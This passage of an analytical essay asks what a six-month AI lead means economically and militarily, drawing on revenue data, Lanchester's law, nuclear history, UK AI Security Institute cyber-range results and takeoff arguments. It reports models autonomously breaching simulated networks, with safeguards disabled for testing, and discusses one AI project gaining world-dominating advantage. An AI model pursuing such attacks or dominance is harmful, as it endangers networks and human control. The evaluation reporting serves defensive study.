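A six-month lag in capability is therefore compatible with a much larger gap in resources. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report on estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group, puts Chinese investment in AI infrastructure in 2026 at about $139 billion and American investment in data centres at about $800 billion. The American figure is almost six times the Chinese one, though the categories may not match exactly.

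### How capability turns into value

None of these conversions measures the economic value of the capability lead itself, which depends on what customers can do with the better model.

In the simplest case, value is proportional to capability, and customers pay for the amount of work a model can do. If we measure that work by task horizon, a six-month lag currently means the leader's horizon is 2.83 times the follower's, so the leader would take 74% of their combined sales. Their shares would stay the same as long as the ratio did, while the leader's advantage in dollars would grow with the market.

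Many jobs need only a certain level of capability. If a model already sorts a company's email correctly, gaining the ability to prove theorems will not improve the sorting. Once the follower's model is good enough for a job, buyers can choose on price, and the leader loses its advantage in that job. With a constant lag of six months, the leader is the only supplier for each new job for six months. It can earn a great deal this way if its models keep becoming able to do valuable new jobs, but it has to keep replacing the ones it loses.

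There are also jobs for which a model is worth almost nothing until it is reliable enough. Suppose a job takes a person h hours, checking a model's attempt takes c hours, and the attempt is good enough with probability p. If the attempt fails, the person does the job as before. The average saving is p × h − c hours, which is positive only when p is greater than c/h. For a ten-hour job that takes two hours to check, even a free model isn't worth using unless it succeeds more than 20% of the time.

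The same job can have both a threshold, the capability needed to do it at all, and a point of sufficiency, beyond which more capability adds no value. While only the leader is above the threshold, its lead is worth nearly the full value of the job. The lead may be worth nothing six months later, when the follower crosses the threshold too.

### Freelance work

The best evidence on thresholds comes from the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in the 2025 paper scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

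GPT-6 Astra came after GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, so Astra was at most four months older than Fable 5.2. On the ten-hour job with two hours of checking, a model that succeeds 21% of the time saves six minutes on average. One that succeeds 41.3% of the time saves more than two hours, or about 20 times as much. Few customers would use the older model for this job, but many might pay for the newer one.

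That result depends on the checking time. If checking takes one hour instead of two, the savings are 1.1 and 3.1 hours, a ratio of less than three. The index doesn't record how long clients would need to check the work, so it can't show how many freelance jobs are close to their threshold. All three models are American, so the scores show what a few months can be worth but not how Chinese models compare.

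Between the two dates, the best agent's odds of success rose by a factor of 27, or about five every six months. If progress were smooth and continued at that pace, a follower six months behind would compare with the leader like this:

| | Leader's success rate | Follower's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| November 2026 | 41% | 12% |
| May 2027 | 79% | 41% |
| November 2027 | 95% | 79% |

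The gap between the two models starts at two percentage points, widens to nearly 40 and then falls to 16, although the lag never changes. For any fixed set of jobs, a lead is worth most midway through this period, because early on neither model is much use and by the end both can do most of the work.

Sales figures also fit the idea of a threshold, though less directly. Ehsan reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. That is a factor of 12.5, and revenue grew by a factor of 12.3. The number of large customers therefore grew about as fast as revenue, as it would if companies reached the point where AI was worth buying at different times. If value rose smoothly with capability, we might expect existing large customers to spend much more each.

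Chinese developers have had a similar experience. *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Z.ai doubled the average price of access to its models in 2026 while use grew more than 40-fold. Because prices rose, the growth most likely came from better models, although demand for AI was rising everywhere.

### When a cheaper model is enough

American companies' use of Chinese models shows that a model some months behind is good enough for many purposes. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, from November 2026, describes a report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees. They found that both startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because these are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor,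 a coding tool. These companies could buy the best American models but choose Chinese ones for at least some of their work.

Rhodium found that most leading Chinese models complete a standard task for $0.04 to $0.50, compared with about $2 to $4 for the most expensive Claude models, according to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). The Claude models therefore cost at least four times as much. The price row in the conversion table, where the follower is always more expensive, does not describe China, where a follower can lag in capability and still be cheaper.

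Gundlach and colleagues found the same split on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. In November 2025, open models gave the best results for the money at low and middle prices, while closed models had most of the highest scores. The better buy depends on how many mistakes the customer can tolerate.

Some American analysts think China could gain a lead of its own with models that are merely good enough. *Two Loops* (March 2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that open models let Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI cheaply. Widespread use then produces specialised data, which could give China advantages that American companies would find hard to copy even if their models scored higher on benchmarks. This is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a possibility.

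American developers have cut their prices only a little, which suggests that good-enough Chinese models are not taking away the value of the frontier. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while its quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Customers still had enough work that the cheaper models could not handle.

### Revenue at the frontier and behind it

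The revenue gap between American and Chinese AI developers is far larger than you would expect from a six-month lag. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives Rhodium's estimates of annual recurring revenue, which is a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic had $65 billion and OpenAI $40 billion. ByteDance led the Chinese developers with about $4 billion, followed by Alibaba with $2.4 billion, and Moonshot had $1 billion. The seven Chinese developers in the study had $10.7 billion combined, about a tenth of the two American companies' total.

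If revenue were proportional to task horizon, the revenue ratio would be about three, not ten. The mismatch is greater for individual companies. Moonshot had the best Chinese model, about five months behind the American frontier, but its revenue was one sixty-fifth of Anthropic's.

The gap looks much smaller when stated as a lag. Anthropic alone passed $10.7 billion in revenue in early 2026, so the seven Chinese developers combined were about seven months behind it. This is close to their lag in capability, but probably by coincidence, since it compares a whole industry with one company that was growing extraordinarily fast.

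Revenue is also a poor measure of how much people use a model. If a Chinese developer charges a tenth of what an American one does, $10.7 billion buys as many tasks from the Chinese developer as $107 billion buys from the American one. The price ratio varies by model and nobody has published a good average, but revenue could differ tenfold with little or no difference in usage.

Open weights make the comparison even harder. Cloud companies can download a Chinese model and sell access to it, usually without paying the developer, although Moonshot is trying to get 30% of such sales. According to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate*, outside companies handled about 75% of the traffic for Z.ai's GLM-5 on one day in September on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to companies running the model they want. The American totals,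 by contrast, include money the developers don't keep. OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, and Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*.

Customers also differ. KrASIA's *China's Z.ai reaches USD 1 billion in ARR* points out that North American businesses are more willing to pay for software, which would favour Anthropic even if Z.ai's models were just as good. The committee chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and a bank or hospital might similarly avoid them out of distrust, without comparing the models' abilities.

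So we can't use the tenfold gap to work out what six months of capability are worth. A better test would compare new and old models from the same developer, sold to the same kinds of customer, but developers don't publish revenue by model. For now, the revenue data show that frontier models command a large premium and that much of the market doesn't need them, but not how the premium would change if the lag were three months or twelve.

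### What the follower gains

One can answer the claim that China is falling further behind by pointing out that the follower's capability is rising as fast as the leader's in percentage terms. In the earlier task-horizon example, the follower went from about six hours to 45 hours in a year, which is a large gain regardless of what the leader did.

Its revenue can rise in the same way. The article on Z.ai's prices estimates that the annualised revenue of China's main AI developers rose from about $4 billion in December 2025 to nearly $13 billion in August 2026, a higher estimate than Rhodium's. Between June and August their annualised revenue grew by about 14% a month, faster than Anthropic's 8% a month between July and October. But Anthropic's was rising by more than $5 billion a month and the Chinese developers' combined total by about $1.5 billion, so the gap in dollars was still widening.

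Each level of capability also gets cheaper to reach. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that the yearly fall ranged from ninefold to 900-fold for other tests and levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of five- to tenfold a year is lower partly because they priced whole benchmark runs. Newer models cost less per word but often write far more before they answer, so the price per word overstates the savings. On either estimate, work that only the leader can do today will be cheap for nearly everyone within a few years.

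Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI capabilities spread so quickly that a lead disappears within months, so governments should not give up safety rules to gain one. His evidence is that the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in 13 months, but a percentage gap in scores, like Stanford's later figure, is a poor measure of the size of a lead. His argument is stronger for any particular capability, which followers tend to reach within months, than for the lead as a whole, because the leader has advanced further by then.

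Falling prices don't make the frontier itself affordable for everyone, either. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they held the cost of a run fixed, progress on GPQA Diamond was only about half as fast. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that newer training methods work mainly by getting models to produce longer reasoning, which makes every use more expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast.

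The price of a given level of capability can fall while the price of the newest models rises, and which trend matters more depends on the buyer. A clinic that needs a model to summarise patients' notes will pay less each year for the same quality, and doesn't need the newest one. A trading firm whose rivals use the newest model may have to pay the rising price to keep up with them.

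## When military advantage depends on months, ratios or thresholds

Armed forces are like the trading firm because the worth of a weapon depends on what the enemy has. But even a large and growing lead in AI by one measure can give a country no military advantage. The value of a six-month lead depends on the kind of contest. In a war of attrition, numbers can make up for quality, while in other contests the outcome may depend on whether a side can do something at all, such as break into a network.

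### Quality against numbers

In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of a battle between two forces that can see and shoot at each other. Each unit still in the fight destroys enemy units at a steady rate, which is its quality. If the leader has A units of quality a, and the follower has B units of quality b, their losses are

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Under these equations, aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so if both sides fight to the end, the side with the higher value of quality × number² wins. This result is known as Lanchester's square law. Number is squared because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

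Suppose AI made each of the leader's drones 2.83 times as good as the follower's, the ratio in task horizon that corresponds to a six-month lag. With 1,000 drones on each side, the leader would destroy all of the follower's and lose about 200. But a side's strength in this calculation grows with the square of its numbers, and 1.68 squared is about 2.83, so a follower with 1,680 drones would fight to a draw. One with 2,000 would win with nearly 1,100 left. China makes most of the world's small drones and might find the extra 680 easier to supply than better software.

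Nobody knows whether quality in battle is proportional to task horizon. If it rose with the square root of task horizon, the follower would need only 30% more drones. The square law also applies only to aimed fire. When both sides shoot blindly into an area, strength is quality × number, and the follower would need 2.83 times as many drones if quality is proportional to task horizon. The law's record in real battles is mixed. The American analyst J. H. Engel showed in 1954 that equations of this kind could reproduce American losses on Iwo Jima, but later studies of the Battle of Kursk found that no simple version fitted well.

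In all these versions, the outcome depends on the ratio, not the absolute difference. If the lag stays at six months and the doubling time is steady, the follower always needs 1.68 times the leader's numbers.

A rout requires a much larger ratio. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but it destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. If each side had started with 3,000 tanks, the square law would require a quality ratio of about 50 to explain these losses. At one doubling every four months, a lag of nearly two years would produce that ratio. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that Iraqi mistakes, such as poorly hidden positions, made the coalition's technology far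 more deadly, so a ratio of 50 may overstate the effect of better equipment alone.

A country can also win battles without achieving its political goals. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to install or keep the governments it wanted.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

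The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The lag was four years, about eight times China's present lag in AI. The ratio of American to Soviet bombs was infinite throughout that time, because the Soviet Union had none.

Its monopoly on atomic weapons let the United States promise to defend Western Europe while sending most of its soldiers home. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, and fear of atomic war may have helped keep Soviet forces from shooting down the planes that supplied the city. But the monopoly didn't prevent the blockade, stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe, or persuade it to accept an American plan for international control of atomic energy.

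One reason was that the United States had very few bombs: nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied the plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but they did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it had too few to win a war outright, so at this stage the absolute number mattered more than the lag or the ratio.

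The monopoly also ended sooner than Americans expected. Spies had passed the design of the Nagasaki bomb to the Soviet Union, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet test, but it took place in August 1949. Anyone planning to use a lead before it runs out needs to forecast the forward-looking lag, and the CIA's forecast was wrong by about four years.

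Later on, arsenals grew enormously:

| | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 | 169 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 | 294 |
| 1962 | about 25,500 | about 3,300 | 8 | about 22,200 |

Between 1949 and 1962, the American lead in nuclear warheads grew more than a hundredfold as a difference but shrank by a factor of about 20 as a ratio. We can't infer much from either change about what the United States could safely do. By the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union could probably have destroyed at least a few American cities even after an American attack. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that any real political leader would consider it a catastrophic blunder to make a decision that brought a single hydrogen bomb down on one of his own cities. Once a rival can retaliate like that,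 another thousand warheads hardly change the leading country's position.

A government that is able to attack may still choose not to. Mateusz notes that the United States did not strike Moscow in the 1950s, when it still had a large military advantage, or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, before North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. He concludes that an American lead in AI would give Washington only a short time to act, and that its record suggests it would not attack.

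### HMS Dreadnought

A new class of weapon can also weaken the country that introduces it. In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns instead of the usual four. Older battleships could not outshoot it, and they could not escape it because its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. *Dreadnought* made those older ships obsolete, and Britain had more of them than any other country.

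Germany laid down no battleships in 1906 while its designers worked on a response to *Dreadnought*. Its first ship of the new type, SMS *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, 34 months after *Dreadnought*. By then Britain had four such battleships. Germany would have needed many years to match Britain's fleet of older battleships, but it was only a few ships behind in the new class.

Britain used those 34 months to build more ships, not to destroy the German navy. Its most senior admiral, John Fisher, who was behind the new design, had suggested attacking the German fleet in harbour, but King Edward VII is said to have told him that he must be mad. At Jutland in 1916, its main battle with the German fleet, Britain had 28 dreadnoughts to Germany's 16, a ratio of 1.75. Under the square law, the German ships would have had to be about three times as good as the British ones to make the fleets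 equal. The German fleet sank more tonnage than it lost, but the British blockade of Germany continued.

The lag of 34 months mattered only until *Nassau* was ready. After that, the lead depended on shipbuilding capacity. AI could have a similar effect if, for example, cheap autonomous drones made aircraft carriers too vulnerable to use. The United States has by far the most carriers, so it would lose the most even if its own companies had made the drones possible.

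### When a model can suddenly break in

Hacking shows most clearly how a small gain in capability can take an attacker from failing every time to succeeding every time. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines that Kimi K3 later attempted. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a newer version of the model completed Cooling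 Tower a few weeks later.

The institute then built a much harder network, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that this took five months, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for the model to find, and its builders followed many of the rules for good defence. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results from 1 December.

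| Range | Model | Results published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
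| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra about four months later, between 10 and 13 November. Sol never got through Zero Energy, while Astra always did. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which implies growth by a factor of only 1.8 in four months. Newer models have improved faster than this trend, so the real factor was probably larger, but the change in success on Zero Energy was still far out of proportion to it.

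The attacks were also cheap. Constantin gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The tests were in some ways easier than a real attack would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the model's safeguards against hacking were off. A government attacking with its own country's model could presumably turn off the safeguards too. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate could still be only about four in five.

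The size of the Chinese lag depends on whether it is measured by a threshold or an average, as Kimi K3 shows. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed one full attack, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. It averaged 17 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so by that measure it was five months behind.

### How long a flaw stays open

A lead in finding flaws is useful only until the flaws are fixed. Suppose the leader's model can find a flaw today, the follower's model will be able to find it L months from now, and defenders need p months to find and fix it. The follower can then use the flaw for p − L months, or not at all if p is smaller than L. With a lag of six months, a flaw that defenders fix in two months is gone before the follower can find it. If they take nine months, the follower has three months to use it.

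The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. If the institute's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap still holds, an open model that could solve Zero Energy would appear between about March and June 2027. The institute warns that the gap may change, and it had not yet seen an open model match Mythos Preview's jump in April.

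The leader has p months to attack, however far behind the other side's models are. It also faces a dilemma, because American and Chinese organisations use much of the same software. If American companies publish a fix for a flaw in Linux, Chinese networks can install it too. If the American government keeps the flaw secret to use it in an attack, American networks stay exposed until a fix comes, and after L months China may find the flaw as well.

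The fixing of software flaws appears to have sped up. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports on a November speech in which Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, and large suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update.

 

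However, a published fix protects only the organisations that install it. Three weeks after Horne's speech, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Many of the attackers used cheap open models. They didn't need frontier models, because their victims had left old flaws unpatched for longer than any plausible lag between the two.

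Fixing flaws doesn't stop the leader from finding more. Zero Energy's builders had followed good practice, and two models still got in. If each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, the leader's advantage returns with every release. If software has a limited number of serious flaws and defenders steadily fix them, the advantage will fade even though the lag stays the same. Nobody yet knows which will happen.

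### From the model to the field

A better model gives armed forces nothing until they have built it into their systems, tested it and trained people to use it. The time this takes is the adoption time. If the follower gets an equally good model L months after the leader, then

lead in fielded systems = L + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

If Chinese models lag American ones by six months, and American forces need 18 months to field a new capability while Chinese forces need ten, China would field it two months before the United States despite having worse models throughout. If the adoption times were reversed, the United States would lead by 14 months. With capability doubling every four months, a 14-month lead is a ratio of about 11, compared with 2.83 for a six-month lead, and the follower would have to outnumber the leader by 3.4 to one to cancel it. These figures are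 invented, but they show that saving eight months in procurement can matter more than a six-month lead in research.

Adoption times differ greatly between weapons. A hacking team can start using a new model within days, so in cyber attacks the fielded lead is close to the model lag. Ships and missiles take years, and the battleship *Nassau* took 26 months from the start of construction to service. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) notes that chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 but nobody had a bomb until 1945. Wu adds that a rival usually needs less time to find a way to resist a new weapon than the leader needs to dominate with it.

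Attackers and defenders can also adopt the same model at different speeds. In Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Dave Chismon of the NCSC warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A bank that lets an AI agent change its systems risks breaking them, while a criminal has little to lose if an attack fails. A country with the best models could therefore still be slow to protect itself.

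### Could a lead in AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a lead of a few months in AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage over China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that countries should not race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. If AI capability is divided into numbered levels, they think a country might need to reach level 30 while its rival is still at level 15 in order to dominate it. They find this more plausible than what supporters of a race seem to imagine, which is that at some point a lead of one level would be enough. To overcome a nuclear deterrent, they suggest, the lead would have to be very large and arrive quickly.

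Simple arithmetic supports them. Outside analysts put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads in 2025. Suppose China could launch all of them, and an attacker could destroy each one with the same probability, independently of the rest:

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | practically zero |
| 99% | 6 | 1 in 400 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
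| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% |

Destroying 99% of China's nuclear warheads instead of 90% would be a great military achievement, but China could still destroy several American cities with the rest. Missile defences might stop some of the surviving warheads, but they would have to be nearly perfect to protect the cities.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that anyone could get so far ahead. A follower can train its model on the outputs of the leader's, and advancing the frontier may keep getting harder. AI companies can't yet keep out a well-resourced state that wants to steal a model. A country that expects a rival to dominate it might also sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't regard any of these points as conclusive, since AI might also improve the labs' security.

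Aschenbrenner had argued the opposite a year earlier. In his view, AI systems much smarter than the best human scientists would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors could then find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He expects this to require a lead of a year or more, but thinks months might be enough if AI progress becomes fast enough. His argument is strongest for hacking, because breaching the command system could disable many weapons at once. The chances in the table would then no longer be independent, and the attacker would not have to find every launcher.

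Much of his scenario still depends on how long adoption takes. Factories have to produce the drones, sensors and interceptors, and a rival with nuclear weapons would be watching those factories. Hacking avoids that delay, but success against a company network is weak evidence that an attack would work against a nuclear command system, which its operators can isolate from other networks. Mateusz recalls that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years of preparation and detailed intelligence about its target. An attacker would also have to succeed the first time, without a full rehearsal. Succeeding in all twelve attempts at a test, though impressive, would not justify risking several cities on a real attack.

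Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond to the possibility of very fast AI progress mainly by saying that humans might lose control of the AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. That risk is a good reason not to race, but it doesn't show that the leader's systems would fail against the rival's missiles. The disagreement is about how much capability a leader could gain in a few months, and how much of it would need new hardware.

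Deterrence could weaken even without such a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country that merely believes its rival can find its weapons may put them on higher alert or use them early. The risk of war by mistake therefore depends on how large a lead each government thinks the other has.

### The measure for each military question

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Who wins a battle of attrition between similar forces? | Ratio of quality in the field, against the square of the ratio in numbers |
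| How long can an attacker use a flaw that only the best models find? | Months until defenders fix it, and the follower's lag |
| Who gains from a new class of weapon? | Lag at first, then the number each side can build |
| Can one country disarm another? | Number of the rival's nuclear weapons that would survive |

The table omits the growing absolute gap in AI capability, measured in hours of task length. Absolute numbers matter for ships, drones and warheads, and a country can lead in AI while falling behind in all three. A leader with a constant six-month lead reaches each new threshold first, but the follower reaches it six months later, or sooner if it deploys its models faster.

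## The argument that faster progress makes a short lead decisive

Six months is a short time in a naval arms race, but it could be most of the time between AI that matches human scientists and AI that far surpasses them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the transition from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI the "takeoff". He argued that the leader's chance of dominating its rivals depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the lag between projects.

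If takeoff lasts days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time, and none is likely to get far ahead. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible. Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, that he found the leaders of earlier technology races were ahead by a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union, for instance, launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed within four months. America's lead over China in AI is ordinary by this standard, but a takeoff short enough to finish within that lead would be unusual.

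### How much a project would have to grow

Grace's guide includes a reply by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who thought that new technologies normally spread before their inventors can use them to dominate anyone. A small group with a technical advantage still does less research than everyone else combined. It also usually sells its technology, which earns more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, it would produce $10 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of world output at the time.

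He allowed for one exception. If the world suddenly discovered that AI research was worth far more than anyone had thought, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. That kind of surprise is less likely now that investors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

Christiano's objection is much weaker when the leader is a country. A billion-dollar team in 2014 would have had to double in size about 16 times, relative to everyone else, to match the rest of the world. Anthropic, with a revenue run rate of $81 billion, would need ten or eleven doublings today. The United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, would need fewer than two. Kokotajlo notes in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that Christiano later agreed a major power could pull ahead in technology and easily win a war.

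### Thirty years of progress in three

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made the best-known argument that a short lead could be decisive. He started from Christiano's forecast that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people thought this forecast ruled out domination by one project, because progress would be gradual and widely shared.

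Kokotajlo replied that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress ran ten times as fast, 30 years of it would fit into three years. If it ran 100 times as fast, 30 years would fit into less than four months, and technology companies often have leads of that length. Kokotajlo therefore estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to dominate the world, even in Christiano's gradual scenario.

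The lead would have to last through several years of rapid change. Kokotajlo thought it could, because spying and leaks depend on people and institutions, which would not become 10 or 100 times faster. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but it was trying to guard a whole economy for decades, whereas an AI company would have to guard one project for a few years.

By this reasoning, if progress ran 60 times as fast as in the industrial era, a six-month lead would be worth 30 years of industrial-era progress. At ten times the speed, it would be worth only five years. A five-year lead could decide a contest in one class of weapon, as *Dreadnought* showed, but it would rarely let a country conquer the world.

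Kokotajlo's historical premise is also open to doubt. He suggested that the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. A critic replied that the German army would have run out of fuel, because neither Germany's reserves nor the industry of 1910 could have supplied enough petrol and steel. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered western Europe first and then used the factories there, or rebuilt its own economy within a year or two. When the critic repeated that those factories could not have kept the tanks running, Kokotajlo conceded that the critic might be right.

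The same critic brought up Afghanistan. When the United States invaded in 2001, most heavy weapons there dated from the war with the Soviet Union, which had ended in 1989. The gap in military technology was therefore close to the 30 years in Kokotajlo's argument, yet the invasion ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo said he wasn't sure what this implied for AI.

The German example shows the more serious problem for a lead in AI. Even if Germany had been 30 years ahead in everything it made, it would still have depended on the suppliers of 1910. A leading AI company would be ahead in one technology and would depend on others for chips, electricity and machinery. Its software could be decades ahead, measured by the old pace of progress, and it would still have to wait for others to build factories.

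### The cost of keeping secrets

Christiano also objected that a project that hoards its inventions earns less than one that sells them, so it can buy fewer computers and less access to other people's inventions. This hardly matters while AI is a curiosity and a laboratory can run on investors' money for years. But if AI is making the whole economy grow rapidly, projects that sell will soon be able to outspend the hoarder. A project with more computing power than all the others combined would already account for a large share of world spending, and Christiano thought it would look more like a coalition of states than a company.

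Kokotajlo answered that a government could avoid the problem by letting companies sell their technology, taxing them, and giving the money to a secret project that used all the public inventions as well as its own. The project's income would then rise with the economy even though it sold nothing.

Another way companies earn money without publishing their methods is to keep the model on their own computers and sell its answers, much as Google has long run a search engine without revealing how it ranks pages. Anthropic earns most of its revenue this way, which fits Kokotajlo's argument better than Christiano's. But rivals can learn from the answers a company sells.

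### Kokotajlo's correction

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in his argument that neither Christiano nor the other critics had noticed. In his *Review* he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone starts innovating ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

He compares the leader and follower to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. Suppose each car gains three metres per second every second, up to a speed of 30 metres per second. When the second car sets off, the first is 13.5 metres ahead. Once both have reached full speed, the first is 90 metres ahead, but they are still three seconds apart. Similarly, if two projects keep all their discoveries secret, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same.

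Now suppose that 90% of the first car's acceleration comes from a wind that blows on both cars equally. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. It speeds both cars up without separating them, so the distance between them grows only slightly. Since they are going much faster, they cover that distance in less time, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

We can put numbers on this using Kokotajlo's assumption that a project's rate of discovery is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. Let A be the leader's ideas and B the follower's, and let c be the share of the leader's progress that comes from public discoveries. Public discoveries add equally to A and B, so they don't change A − B. Only private discoveries do. If the follower is equally good at making them for its size, the percentage growth rate of A − B is 1 − c times that of A. When the pace of discovery has risen by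 a factor of s, then

lead in ideas = starting lead in ideas × s^(1 − c)

lead in time ≈ starting lead in time ÷ s^c

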